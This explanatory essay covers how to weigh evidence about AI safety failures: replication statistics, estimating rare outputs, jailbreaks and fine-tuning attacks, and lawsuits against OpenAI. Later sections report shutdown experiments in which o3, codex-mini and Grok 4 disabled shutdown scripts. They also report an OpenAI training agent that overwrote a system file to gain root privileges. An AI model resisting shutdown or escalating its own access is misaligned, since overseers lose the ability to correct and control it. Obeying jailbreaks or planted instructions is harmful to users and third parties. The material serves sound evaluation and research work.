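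Screenshots are easy to share and fake. One viral post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a user and showed an apparent notice of the ban from Claude. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real* reports the company's denial. Outsiders had to weigh the screenshot against the company's word, which was good evidence in this case because Anthropic knows which notices its software can display. "Our model would never say that" is a much weaker denial, because no company knows every text its model might write. It also assumes the safety claim that the screenshot is supposed to test.

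In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the challenges facing aging adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini told him that he was a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." The student's chat log was public, according to a copy of the Windows Central article on the case, so readers could see the homework questions leading up to the message. A screenshot alone would have looked like a hoax. Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die* quotes Google's statement, which called the reply an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give and said that it had violated the company's policies.

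The shared log showed no visible request that prompted the message, but a hidden cause was still possible, such as custom instructions that the share page didn't display. Google's statement makes that unlikely, since the company could check its own records and had every reason to mention a trick if it had found one. In general, a provider's confirmation of an embarrassing output is stronger evidence than its denial.

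PPC Land reported more hostile Gemini replies on 15 November, after a user answered "But I don't want to". The only evidence was screenshots on X. The confirmed message makes them more believable. But the user's wording suggests that they were continuing the student's conversation. If so, the screenshots show Gemini carrying on a conversation that had already turned hostile, which is a different failure from turning hostile over homework.

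An API log is easier to forge than a share link, but it ranks higher because it can show the model version, system prompt and temperature the tester requested. A judge needs those details to settle assumption A2 or to rerun the test. OpenAI's API also returns a "fingerprint" that helps users notice when the system behind it has changed. However, the log shows the model the tester requested, which may not be the model that replied. For example, Anthropic passes some Fable requests to an Opus model.

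Only the provider's server log can settle whether a reported failure happened, and outsiders rarely see it. OpenAI has acknowledged that labs usually can't share real conversations with independent researchers for privacy reasons, so often only the labs have the most informative evidence. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold a conversation when the user who took part in it asks for its release. If a provider disputes that user's transcript and still won't produce its own record or let an independent auditor see it, the judge shouldn't give the denial much weight.

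### What a failed replication shows

Without a server log, people usually try to reproduce the output. Suppose the model fails on a given prompt with probability *p*, and runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance that 100 reruns all show no failure is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) runs, which rounds up to 2,995. When *p* is small, the number of runs needed is about 3/*p*.

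| True failure rate | Chance that 100 reruns show nothing | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

If the tester in the hacking example invented the transcript and the model never fails, 100 reruns will certainly show no failures. If the transcript is genuine and the model fails once in 1,000 runs, 100 reruns will still show no failures nine times out of ten. A clean set of reruns is therefore almost equally likely in both cases and seldom shows that the report was false. It counts against a report that the failure happens often. If the tester had said that the model writes break-in programs "about half the time", even ten clean reruns under the same conditions would mean that part of the report was wrong.

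Most failures that become famous are probably rare. When one chatbot user in a million gets a shocking reply, that user posts it, and nobody posts the ordinary replies. A one-in-a-million failure still occurs about once a day in a product that handles a million requests a day, but anyone trying to reproduce it would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The formula also assumes that the reruns repeat the original conditions, and small differences can matter a lot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used Grok-3 to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of the 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would reply harmfully from about one in a million to 19 percent,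 though estimates as low as one in a million are uncertain. Someone who retypes a reported prompt from memory could easily be testing a request with a very different failure rate.

The test software also affects the result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the same jailbreak method against Llama 3.1 8B with slightly different formatting, filtering and numerical precision, all of which a competent researcher might have chosen. The attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, and fell to 47 percent when they removed the system prompt.

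Reruns at temperature 0 mostly repeat the same reply, so a hundred of them don't count as a hundred independent attempts, and they provide little evidence about a failure that occurred at a higher temperature. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them.

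Larsen recommends only one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and ten when a tester combines several temperatures. This is good advice for finding out what a model usually does, but it doesn't help with a claim that the model *never* does something. A model that refuses a prompt 19 times and writes a break-in program once usually refuses, but not always.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

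A developer who runs 1,000 tests without seeing a reported failure can't conclude that the report is fake, because that result can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains more generally that when a behavior is much rarer than 1 in *n*, a sample of *n* will almost always contain no instances of it, so counting failures can't distinguish one small probability from another.

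*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests that produce no failures. The method uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply to it will show the unwanted behavior. A tester can estimate this by sampling many replies, or sometimes from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence. Two queries may both get refusals in a test even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance.

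Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score should fall along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to much larger numbers of queries.

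Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1 percent of at least 1 in 1,000. The method predicts that the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 180, and the riskiest in 100,000 of about 1 in 50. Even if the developer saw no failures in the test, it can predict from the same data that users will see some.

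To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

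Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than judging whole replies. In a smaller test that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords, the method was right 75 percent of the time in predicting when the highest probability would exceed one half. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. A forecast can therefore show that a reported failure is plausible, or that the developer should have expected something like it, but not that a particular report is genuine.

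For a single reported prompt, Angell and colleagues offer a more direct method, importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, each instance counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually have found no failures. The method requires access to the weights, so the developer can use it to check a disputed transcript, but an ordinary user of a commercial model can't.

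*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often rare behaviors occur. Outsiders can use it because it needs only prompts and replies. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long reply, 1 in 10 of those replies is very long, and 1 in 10 of those is extremely long, then 1 prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. The tester can estimate each step from a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. But they built the prompts from a mathematical distribution over tokens rather than from users' prompts, and they warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

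In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real, anonymized conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and that their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some were off by a factor of about ten. Algeria Tech News adds that the method can't reliably detect behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If Gemini's message to the student was rarer than that, a similar simulation at Google would probably have missed it.

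None of these methods alone can settle a dispute about one transcript. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested ways of generating realistic examples of a model's rare behaviors, using simple text patterns as the behaviors, and found that none was both efficient and faithful to what the model would produce. A developer may make a serious attempt to reproduce a genuine output and still fail.

### When one output is enough

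One unreplicated output is enough to establish A1 when a server log, a share link or the provider's own admission supports it. Popper held that a few stray observations shouldn't overturn a theory, and that scientists should reject it only when they find a reproducible effect. But requiring a commercial model to repeat the exact wording of a reply would excuse almost any rare failure. A universal claim about a model that samples at random covers every output, however unlikely. The judge needs replication only when good records are missing, because if the provider's log confirms that the model wrote the break-in program, a thousand later refusals don't change that.

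Sometimes the output is also partial evidence that the failure happened. If a reply contains a password that only the developer's staff knew, the tester can hardly have made it up. Anyone can run a break-in program to see whether it works, but that doesn't show who wrote it. To refute the claim that the snapshot *cannot* write one, the tester needs a record of the snapshot doing so, or enough reruns to get another.

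Any statistical claim or comparison between models needs a measured rate, as does any other dispute about how often something happens. Small samples can make comparisons between models misleading. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if a jailbreak works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42 to 58 percent. Another model that failed on 65 of the 150 might be no safer. Anyone judging the claim also has to check what the rate counts. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes between the probability of failure in a task or conversation, the number of failures per response or per hour, and the expected severity. A model that fails in 1 in 1,000 replies fails in about 1 in 50 conversations if each has 20 replies and the failures are independent.

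Judging whether a repair worked also requires knowing how often the failure occurred before it. Google said it had taken action to prevent outputs like Gemini's message to the student. If the original failure rate for that conversation was 1 in 1,000, getting only polite replies in 100 reruns would be almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the model would probably have passed the same test before it.

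## Deciding whether the input fell within the claim

Suppose the provider's log shows that on 12 June the coding assistant gave a user a working break-in program while running the weights, system prompt and classifiers named in the developer's claim. The developer replies that the user tricked the assistant. It is disputing assumption A3, that the claim covered this kind of request from this kind of user. The developer specified dates, versions and tools, but wrote only "users" for who might ask and how. Most readers would take that to include people who try hard to get a break-in program, since such requests are rarely accidental. The developer may have been thinking of programmers who want help with their code.

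### Sorting inputs by access

Inputs fall roughly into four groups. Ordinary use is what the developer built the product for, such as debugging code or answering homework questions like those that came before Gemini's message to the Michigan student. Unusual but innocent use comes from people who want nothing forbidden but write in a language that was rare in the model's training data, paste in a corrupted file, or keep one conversation going for months. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Privileged access means having something ordinary users lack, such as the model's weights, the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), or a version with its safeguards switched off.

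Failures in ordinary use count against almost any safety claim. Developers do less testing on unusual but innocent inputs, yet users of a popular product are certain to enter some, so "nobody would normally type that" is rarely a good reason to exclude a failure.

The judge should sort by the input and the access, and ignore what the person wanted. The model receives text and has no independent way to check the motive behind it. If an innocent user could have sent the same message, the failure counts against a claim about innocent use, even if a tester sent it hoping for exactly this result. The access that each kind of input requires is usually easier to establish:

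| Kind of input | Access it requires | Who has that access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or unusual request | An account, and sometimes not even that | Any user |
| Jailbreak that a person writes or copies | An account | Any user |
| Jailbreak that a program finds by trial and error | An account or API key that allows a very large number of requests | Paying customers, mostly |
| Instructions hidden in material the model reads | The ability to put text into a web page, email or file | Almost anyone, without an account |
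| Jailbreak that a program computes from a model's internals | The weights of that model, or sometimes of a similar one | Anyone, if the weights are public |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Depends on what the developer offers |
| Switching off safeguards | The developer's permission, or the weights | Staff, some outside testers, anyone who holds the weights |

Hidden instructions differ from the usual jailbreak because the user may be innocent. If an assistant summarizes a web page and obeys a command a stranger planted there, the developer can't say that the user misused the product.

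### Why security engineers count jailbreaks

Security engineers treat attackers as part of the environment in which a system has to work. A bank's claim that its website is secure would not reassure customers if it excluded people trying to steal money. Similarly, a claim that a model doesn't help with cyberattacks is mainly about people who want such help, and they have every reason to try again after a refusal. If the claim excludes jailbreaks, it covers only attackers who give up after being refused.

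Developers also know that jailbreaks will happen. In its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the effort required varied greatly. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts took about 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier.

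These results refute the claim that no jailbreak works on any of those systems, at least as they were when the institute tested them. They don't refute a claim that getting past the safeguards takes an expert several hours. That claim applies only to the first attacker, because others can copy a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Because the institute sometimes tests with relaxed safeguards, anyone citing one of its jailbreaks as evidence against a safety claim about a commercial product has to check that it also worked for someone with a customer's access.

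### What a jailbreak shows about the model itself

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online essay, argues that jailbreaks are evidence that safety training fails to give models the rule their developers intended. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule, well represented in the training data, and developers reinforce it heavily and have strong commercial reasons to get it right. Models also appear able to tell that jailbreak requests are harmful. Yet superficial changes that wouldn't fool a person who understood the rule have repeatedly been enough to get an answer. According to the essay, training produced a narrower habit that matches the rule on familiar requests but diverges from it on unfamiliar ones.

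Commenters on the essay offered two replies. One is that many jailbreaks work by deception. The attacker invents circumstances in which answering would be right, and the model accepts a story that almost no human would believe. On this view the model is gullible, but its moral judgment is sound given what it has accepted. The other reply is that a language model can play many characters, and some jailbreaks move it from the helpful assistant its developer trained to a character without scruples. The assistant may therefore have good values but not be the character answering.

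A judge can check the deception reply against the transcript by asking whether the request would have been acceptable if the attacker's story had been true. If so, the model's failure was mainly gullibility. The deception reply can't explain successful jailbreaks that contain no story, some of which look like gibberish to humans. The commenters disagreed about which kind is more common. One pointed out that collections of real jailbreaks could settle the question, but nobody used them.

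The reply about characters helps a developer less. Someone who receives a bomb recipe doesn't care which character supplied it, and the essay's defender said much the same in the discussion, arguing that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. If a few lines of text can replace the well-behaved assistant with another character, the developer's claim of good values covers only the answers the assistant itself gives.

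### Two sides defending different claims

Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides write down the claim they have in mind. Here are three that a developer might make about the coding assistant:

- **Misuse:** no customer can get a working break-in program out of it.
- **Learned rule:** it applies the rule against helping intruders even to requests unlike those in its training.
- **Aims:** it does not try to break into computers on its own initiative.

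A jailbreak that produces a working program refutes the misuse claim. It also counts against the learned-rule claim, unless deception explains it, but it is little evidence against the claim about aims, since the attacker supplied the aim. If the assistant instead breaks into a server while it is supposed to be fixing a web page, that casts serious doubt on the claim about aims, even if nobody has ever jailbroken the product.

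If a developer has promised protection against misuse and someone jailbreaks the model, the developer changes the subject by replying that the model "has good values". So does a critic who presents the transcript as proof that the model wants to hurt people.

The misuse claim as worded above is probably too strong for any current model. One commenter on the essay first cited a theorem by Yotam Wolf and colleagues as proof that, if a model has even a tiny chance of some behavior, a suitable prompt can make that behavior almost certain. The commenter withdrew this after rereading the paper, which proves something more complicated. Another commenter objected that defense isn't hopeless even if a dangerous input exists. Every password is an input that defeats a security system, and passwords work because they are too hard to find. By this standard, a developer should claim that a jailbreak requires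 a certain amount of skill, time or money, which testers can measure.

### What developers promise about jailbreaks

Developers' documents differ on whether jailbreaks count. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, lists robustness as one possible protection against malicious users. Robustness here means that the model refuses to give dangerous help, even when users try to jailbreak it. When OpenAI relies on this protection, a successful jailbreak for that kind of help clearly falls within the claim. The framework also lists other protections, such as monitoring, so one jailbreak doesn't show that all of them failed.

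Anthropic made a narrower promise in May 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It aimed them mainly at extended help with building such weapons and at universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of forbidden requests. A trick that gets the model to answer a single forbidden question is a failure of its training, but it doesn't refute that promise.

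System cards mostly report measurements. Anthropic's figure for how often Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests as an agent, for instance, describes one set of requests and is no guarantee about others. A jailbreak outside that set doesn't make the figure false, though it may show that the set was too easy. (Whether to accept a success rate that a developer announces only after a jailbreak is a separate problem.)

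People often misread the rules of bug bounties, which are programs that pay outsiders to report flaws. When OpenAI opened its general bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, reasoning that problems with a model's replies are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. The exclusion limited what OpenAI would pay for, but it didn't imply that jailbreaks were harmless or fell outside OpenAI's safety claims.

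In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. A jailbreak that got nine answers would not have won the prize but would still have been a serious failure. Anthropic has likewise offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against its weapons protections. These rules are more useful to a judge as evidence of what a company expects than as a test of what counts as a failure, because a developer that offers money for jailbreaks can't later say they were unforeseeable.

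### Fine-tuning and open weights

Whether an attack requires privileged access depends on how the developer releases the model. If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, only its staff and perhaps a few invited testers can retrain the model, so a failure that appears only after retraining is not evidence about what customers will encounter. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model and the developer cannot prevent it, so fine-tuning is part of the model's ordinary use.

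Many commercial models fall between these cases because developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. They found that training on harmless data also weakened refusals, to a lesser extent. A business can therefore unintentionally make a model less safe by fine-tuning it on its own customer emails. Fine-tuning was privileged access from the point of view of ChatGPT users, but OpenAI advertised it to business customers.

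Failures of a fine-tuned copy don't contradict a claim about the original weights, but for an open-weight model the public also needs to know what others can turn the model into, and with how much effort. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and reported that the result stayed below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. If somebody now fine-tunes gpt-oss into a capable weapons adviser, OpenAI can't dismiss the failure on the grounds that it required privileged access, because its claim covered that situation.

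### The New York Times and the charge of hacking

Whether an input was fair can also become a legal question. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and gave examples. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss four of the seven copyright claims against it. The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles* reports OpenAI's charge that the newspaper used "deceptive prompts". OpenAI also said that the Times had paid someone to hack its products. The Times's lawyers replied that this was simply using the product to look for evidence of copying.

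In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims and let others continue. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he held that the publishers' many examples, together with their allegations of widely publicized copying by ChatGPT's users, made it plausible that users were infringing copyright. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible, so he didn't have to decide whether the Times's prompts were fair. But his ruling concerned what users do, and those prompts were only part of the evidence.

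Better evidence on users came from their conversations. OpenAI, citing privacy, resisted handing over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs, but in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld the order to produce them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one per 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates.

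The argument about hacking does not apply to this evidence, because the prompts came from users rather than from anyone preparing a lawsuit. The twenty-four cases refute a claim that ChatGPT never reproduces the publishers' text for its users, but they are consistent with OpenAI's actual position that it does so extremely rarely. At the observed rate, if each of the more than one billion people who OpenAI says use its models held a single conversation, about 1,200 would receive a verbatim passage. Most of those passages would be short, since the longest that the experts identified were 29 and 43 words.

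The publishers dispute whether the sample is representative. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* describes their allegation that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. They argue that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are the most likely to delete their chats. If a third of all conversations were missing, and these were ten times as likely as the rest to contain copied text, the true rate would be four times the measured one, or about one in 210,000. The deletions could therefore greatly affect a claim about how often copying happens, but even on this pessimistic assumption copying would be rare.

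The brief also describes tests with deliberate prompting. OpenAI's expert found no copying in over 68,000 replies to questions about 710 randomly chosen articles. He then tested 19 articles with adversarial techniques that OpenAI says "no ordinary user would conceive of", and extracted 2.3 percent of their content on average. Experts for three of the publisher groups used more than 250 million prompts, non-public models and settings that exist only in the API. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' articles.

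OpenAI's objection to the publishers' tests is good if the claim is about ChatGPT's users, because they don't have access to non-public models. The objection fails if the claim is only that the models retain recoverable passages of the articles, even if the prompts were strange.

OpenAI also changed the product during the dispute by adding a filter to block such copying. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over 88 million older logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, the size of the two sets combined. This is about one in 1.6 million, so the older logs don't seem to have revealed a higher rate.

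No court has yet decided how much weight the "hacked" examples deserve. Judge Stein dismissed some further claims on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In September all sides asked him to rule without a trial, but a trial is still possible (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). The publishers did not seek judgment against OpenAI on ChatGPT's outputs because they are waiting for a decision on their request for sanctions. In that request, the newspapers accuse OpenAI of deleting evidence and misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (Copyhype, 2026).

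### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes the company's argument that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had contributed to the harm.

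*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) lists the terms of use that OpenAI relied on. They prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and prohibit anyone from bypassing its protections or using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), and that he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It accused the family of quoting selectively from his chats. Outsiders can't check this because the logs are under seal.

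The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The complaint says OpenAI could have intervened. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that the company blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The copyright filter that helps OpenAI in New York is therefore being used against it in California. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI AI product liability lawsuit* reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI knew its design would endanger minors without better protections.

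OpenAI's strongest point concerns causation. One hundred referrals to help, and a history of suicidal thoughts that began years earlier, matter to a jury deciding whether ChatGPT caused a death. They are less relevant to a claim that ChatGPT does not encourage self-harm, because a bad reply still counts against that claim when many others were good. The referrals also weaken the argument that the conversation fell outside the claim's scope. ChatGPT gave them because OpenAI had trained it for conversations with people in crisis, so it is hard to call such a conversation an unforeseeable use.

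On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This made it harder for the company to argue that the input fell outside its safety claim. A user in distress who talks to a chatbot for months is unusual but foreseeable, and is not an attacker.

No court has ruled on the misuse defense. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused all of them until a trial judge was assigned. The closest guidance comes from a related death case in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Seeborg refused to pause it in favor of the state proceedings, partly because liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks a company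 knew about. California's standard jury instructions similarly make misuse a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

### Two questions for any exclusion

When a developer says an input was out of scope, the judge should ask whether the developer wrote the exclusion before the failure and whether it could have expected such inputs from its real users.

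A developer can reasonably exclude inputs from a safety claim if it does so in advance and real users can't send them. For example, a claim about a hosted model can exclude retrained copies if nobody outside the company can retrain the model. If the developer didn't exclude an input in advance and its users were bound to send it, a failure on that input counts fully against the claim.

The other two combinations are harder. Sometimes a developer excludes in advance inputs it expects, as OpenAI's terms do with conversations about self-harm. Terms of use are rules for the user, though, and don't by themselves limit what a company has claimed about its product. If a developer writes such an exclusion into the claim itself, the failure can't refute the claim, but only because it never covered the people most at risk. The judge should then report that the developer has made no claim about those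 people, not that the claim passed the test. A claim that a model won't help attackers, with attackers excluded, is like Le Roy's law about freely falling bodies, which no falling body could refute.

Sometimes the developer wrote no exclusion because the input was unforeseeable, such as a new kind of attack that needs equipment nobody had when it made the claim. The failure still refutes a universal claim as worded. The developer may reasonably narrow the next version of the claim, but it can't apply the narrower wording to the old failure.

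In the Times case, OpenAI's complaint about non-public models holds up on both questions when the claim is about ChatGPT. Its complaint about deceptive prompts is weaker on the question of what users do, because OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim articles, which suggests that some users make such requests.

The developer of the coding assistant could have avoided the argument about 12 June by adding two sentences to its claim:

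> This claim covers anything a person with a standard account can type, upload or link to, including attempts to get round our safeguards. It does not cover copies of the model that customers have fine-tuned.

With this wording, the failure counts whether or not the user tricked the assistant. If the program had come from a fine-tuned copy, the exclusion would keep it from counting against the claim, because people who use the website can't fine-tune anything. A business that buys the developer's fine-tuning service would need a separate claim about what its own copy might do.

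## Deciding whether the output was misbehavior

With those two sentences in its claim, the developer can't dismiss the program of 12 June by saying that the user tricked the assistant. But the claim covers only code for breaking into a computer that the user has "no permission to enter", so the developer may reply that the user owned the computer, or that it was a practice machine that anyone may attack. If either reply is correct, the claim is still true even though the assistant wrote a working break-in program. The dispute is then about assumption A4, that the output was misbehavior.

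A few facts about the user can often settle whether a chatbot's output was misbehavior. Agents are harder to judge because they usually go wrong while carrying out a task somebody gave them.

### Four standards for one action

OpenAI describes a training exercise in which an agent had to post on a social media site hosted on the local machine. The post's "updated time" had to show a particular date and hour, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with root privileges, which allow unrestricted control of the machine. It overwrote a system file to give itself the same privileges and then changed the time.

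Whether this was misbehavior depends on the standard:

| Standard | What the judge asks | The changed time |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Did the agent do what the words required? | Passes, since the post showed the required time |
| Evident intention | Is this what the person who wrote the instruction meant? | Fails, since nobody who wants a post dated correctly is asking the agent to take over the machine |
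| Written specification | Does the action break a rule the developer laid down beforehand? | Fails if the rules confine the agent to the tools it was given, and otherwise passes |
| Harm to others | Did anyone outside the task lose anything? | Passes, as far as OpenAI reports |

OpenAI's training process rewarded the agent, making similar behavior more likely. OpenAI now describes this kind of behavior as out of scope, but concedes that the boundary is hard to draw in training because hidden shortcuts are sometimes what a user wants from an intelligent agent.

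The judge should take the standard from the safety claim, using the written rules for "our agent stays within the permissions it was given" and the harm standard for "our agent never damages other people's systems." A developer who made the first claim and, after a failure, argues that nobody was hurt has changed the claim's meaning, as in Grünbaum's buttermilk example.

Some claims are about what a model is trying to do, such as "It does not try to break into computers on its own initiative." A description of the action alone cannot refute such a claim. The longest public argument over a claim of this kind concerns models that resisted shutdown.

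### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models simple math problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that the computer it was running on would shut down. OpenAI's o3 modified or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs, which let it continue with the problems. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs.

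Commenters objected that Palisade had given the models conflicting orders, since a model that allows the shutdown can't finish the problems. Palisade reran the test with clearer wording. One version told the models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47 percent of runs. When Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize, the models disobeyed it more often.

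Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and reached a different conclusion. It used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, the step that triggered the shutdown. A model that looked through the files first had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs when it had no warning, and in 84 percent when the instructions told it in advance to allow a shutdown. In the remaining 16 percent, the model always mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress in its written reasoning, and in most of these runs it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

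The team then told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and that it should keep asking for problems after the notice. It added the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure had counted this as resistance. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and compliance stayed at 100 percent when the instructions added that a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive.

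Palisade's later paper, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covers thirteen models. The table lists the paper's figures, as summarized in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), alongside DeepMind's results for Gemini. The two teams measured different things, so the table shows how the instructions affected each model but doesn't rank the models.

| Team and model | No instruction to allow shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown has priority over everything |
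|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (did not comply at once) | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| Palisade, o3 (resisted) | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Palisade, GPT-5 (resisted) | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| Palisade, Grok 4 (resisted) | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |

An intermediate wording, which told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, left resistance at 67 percent.

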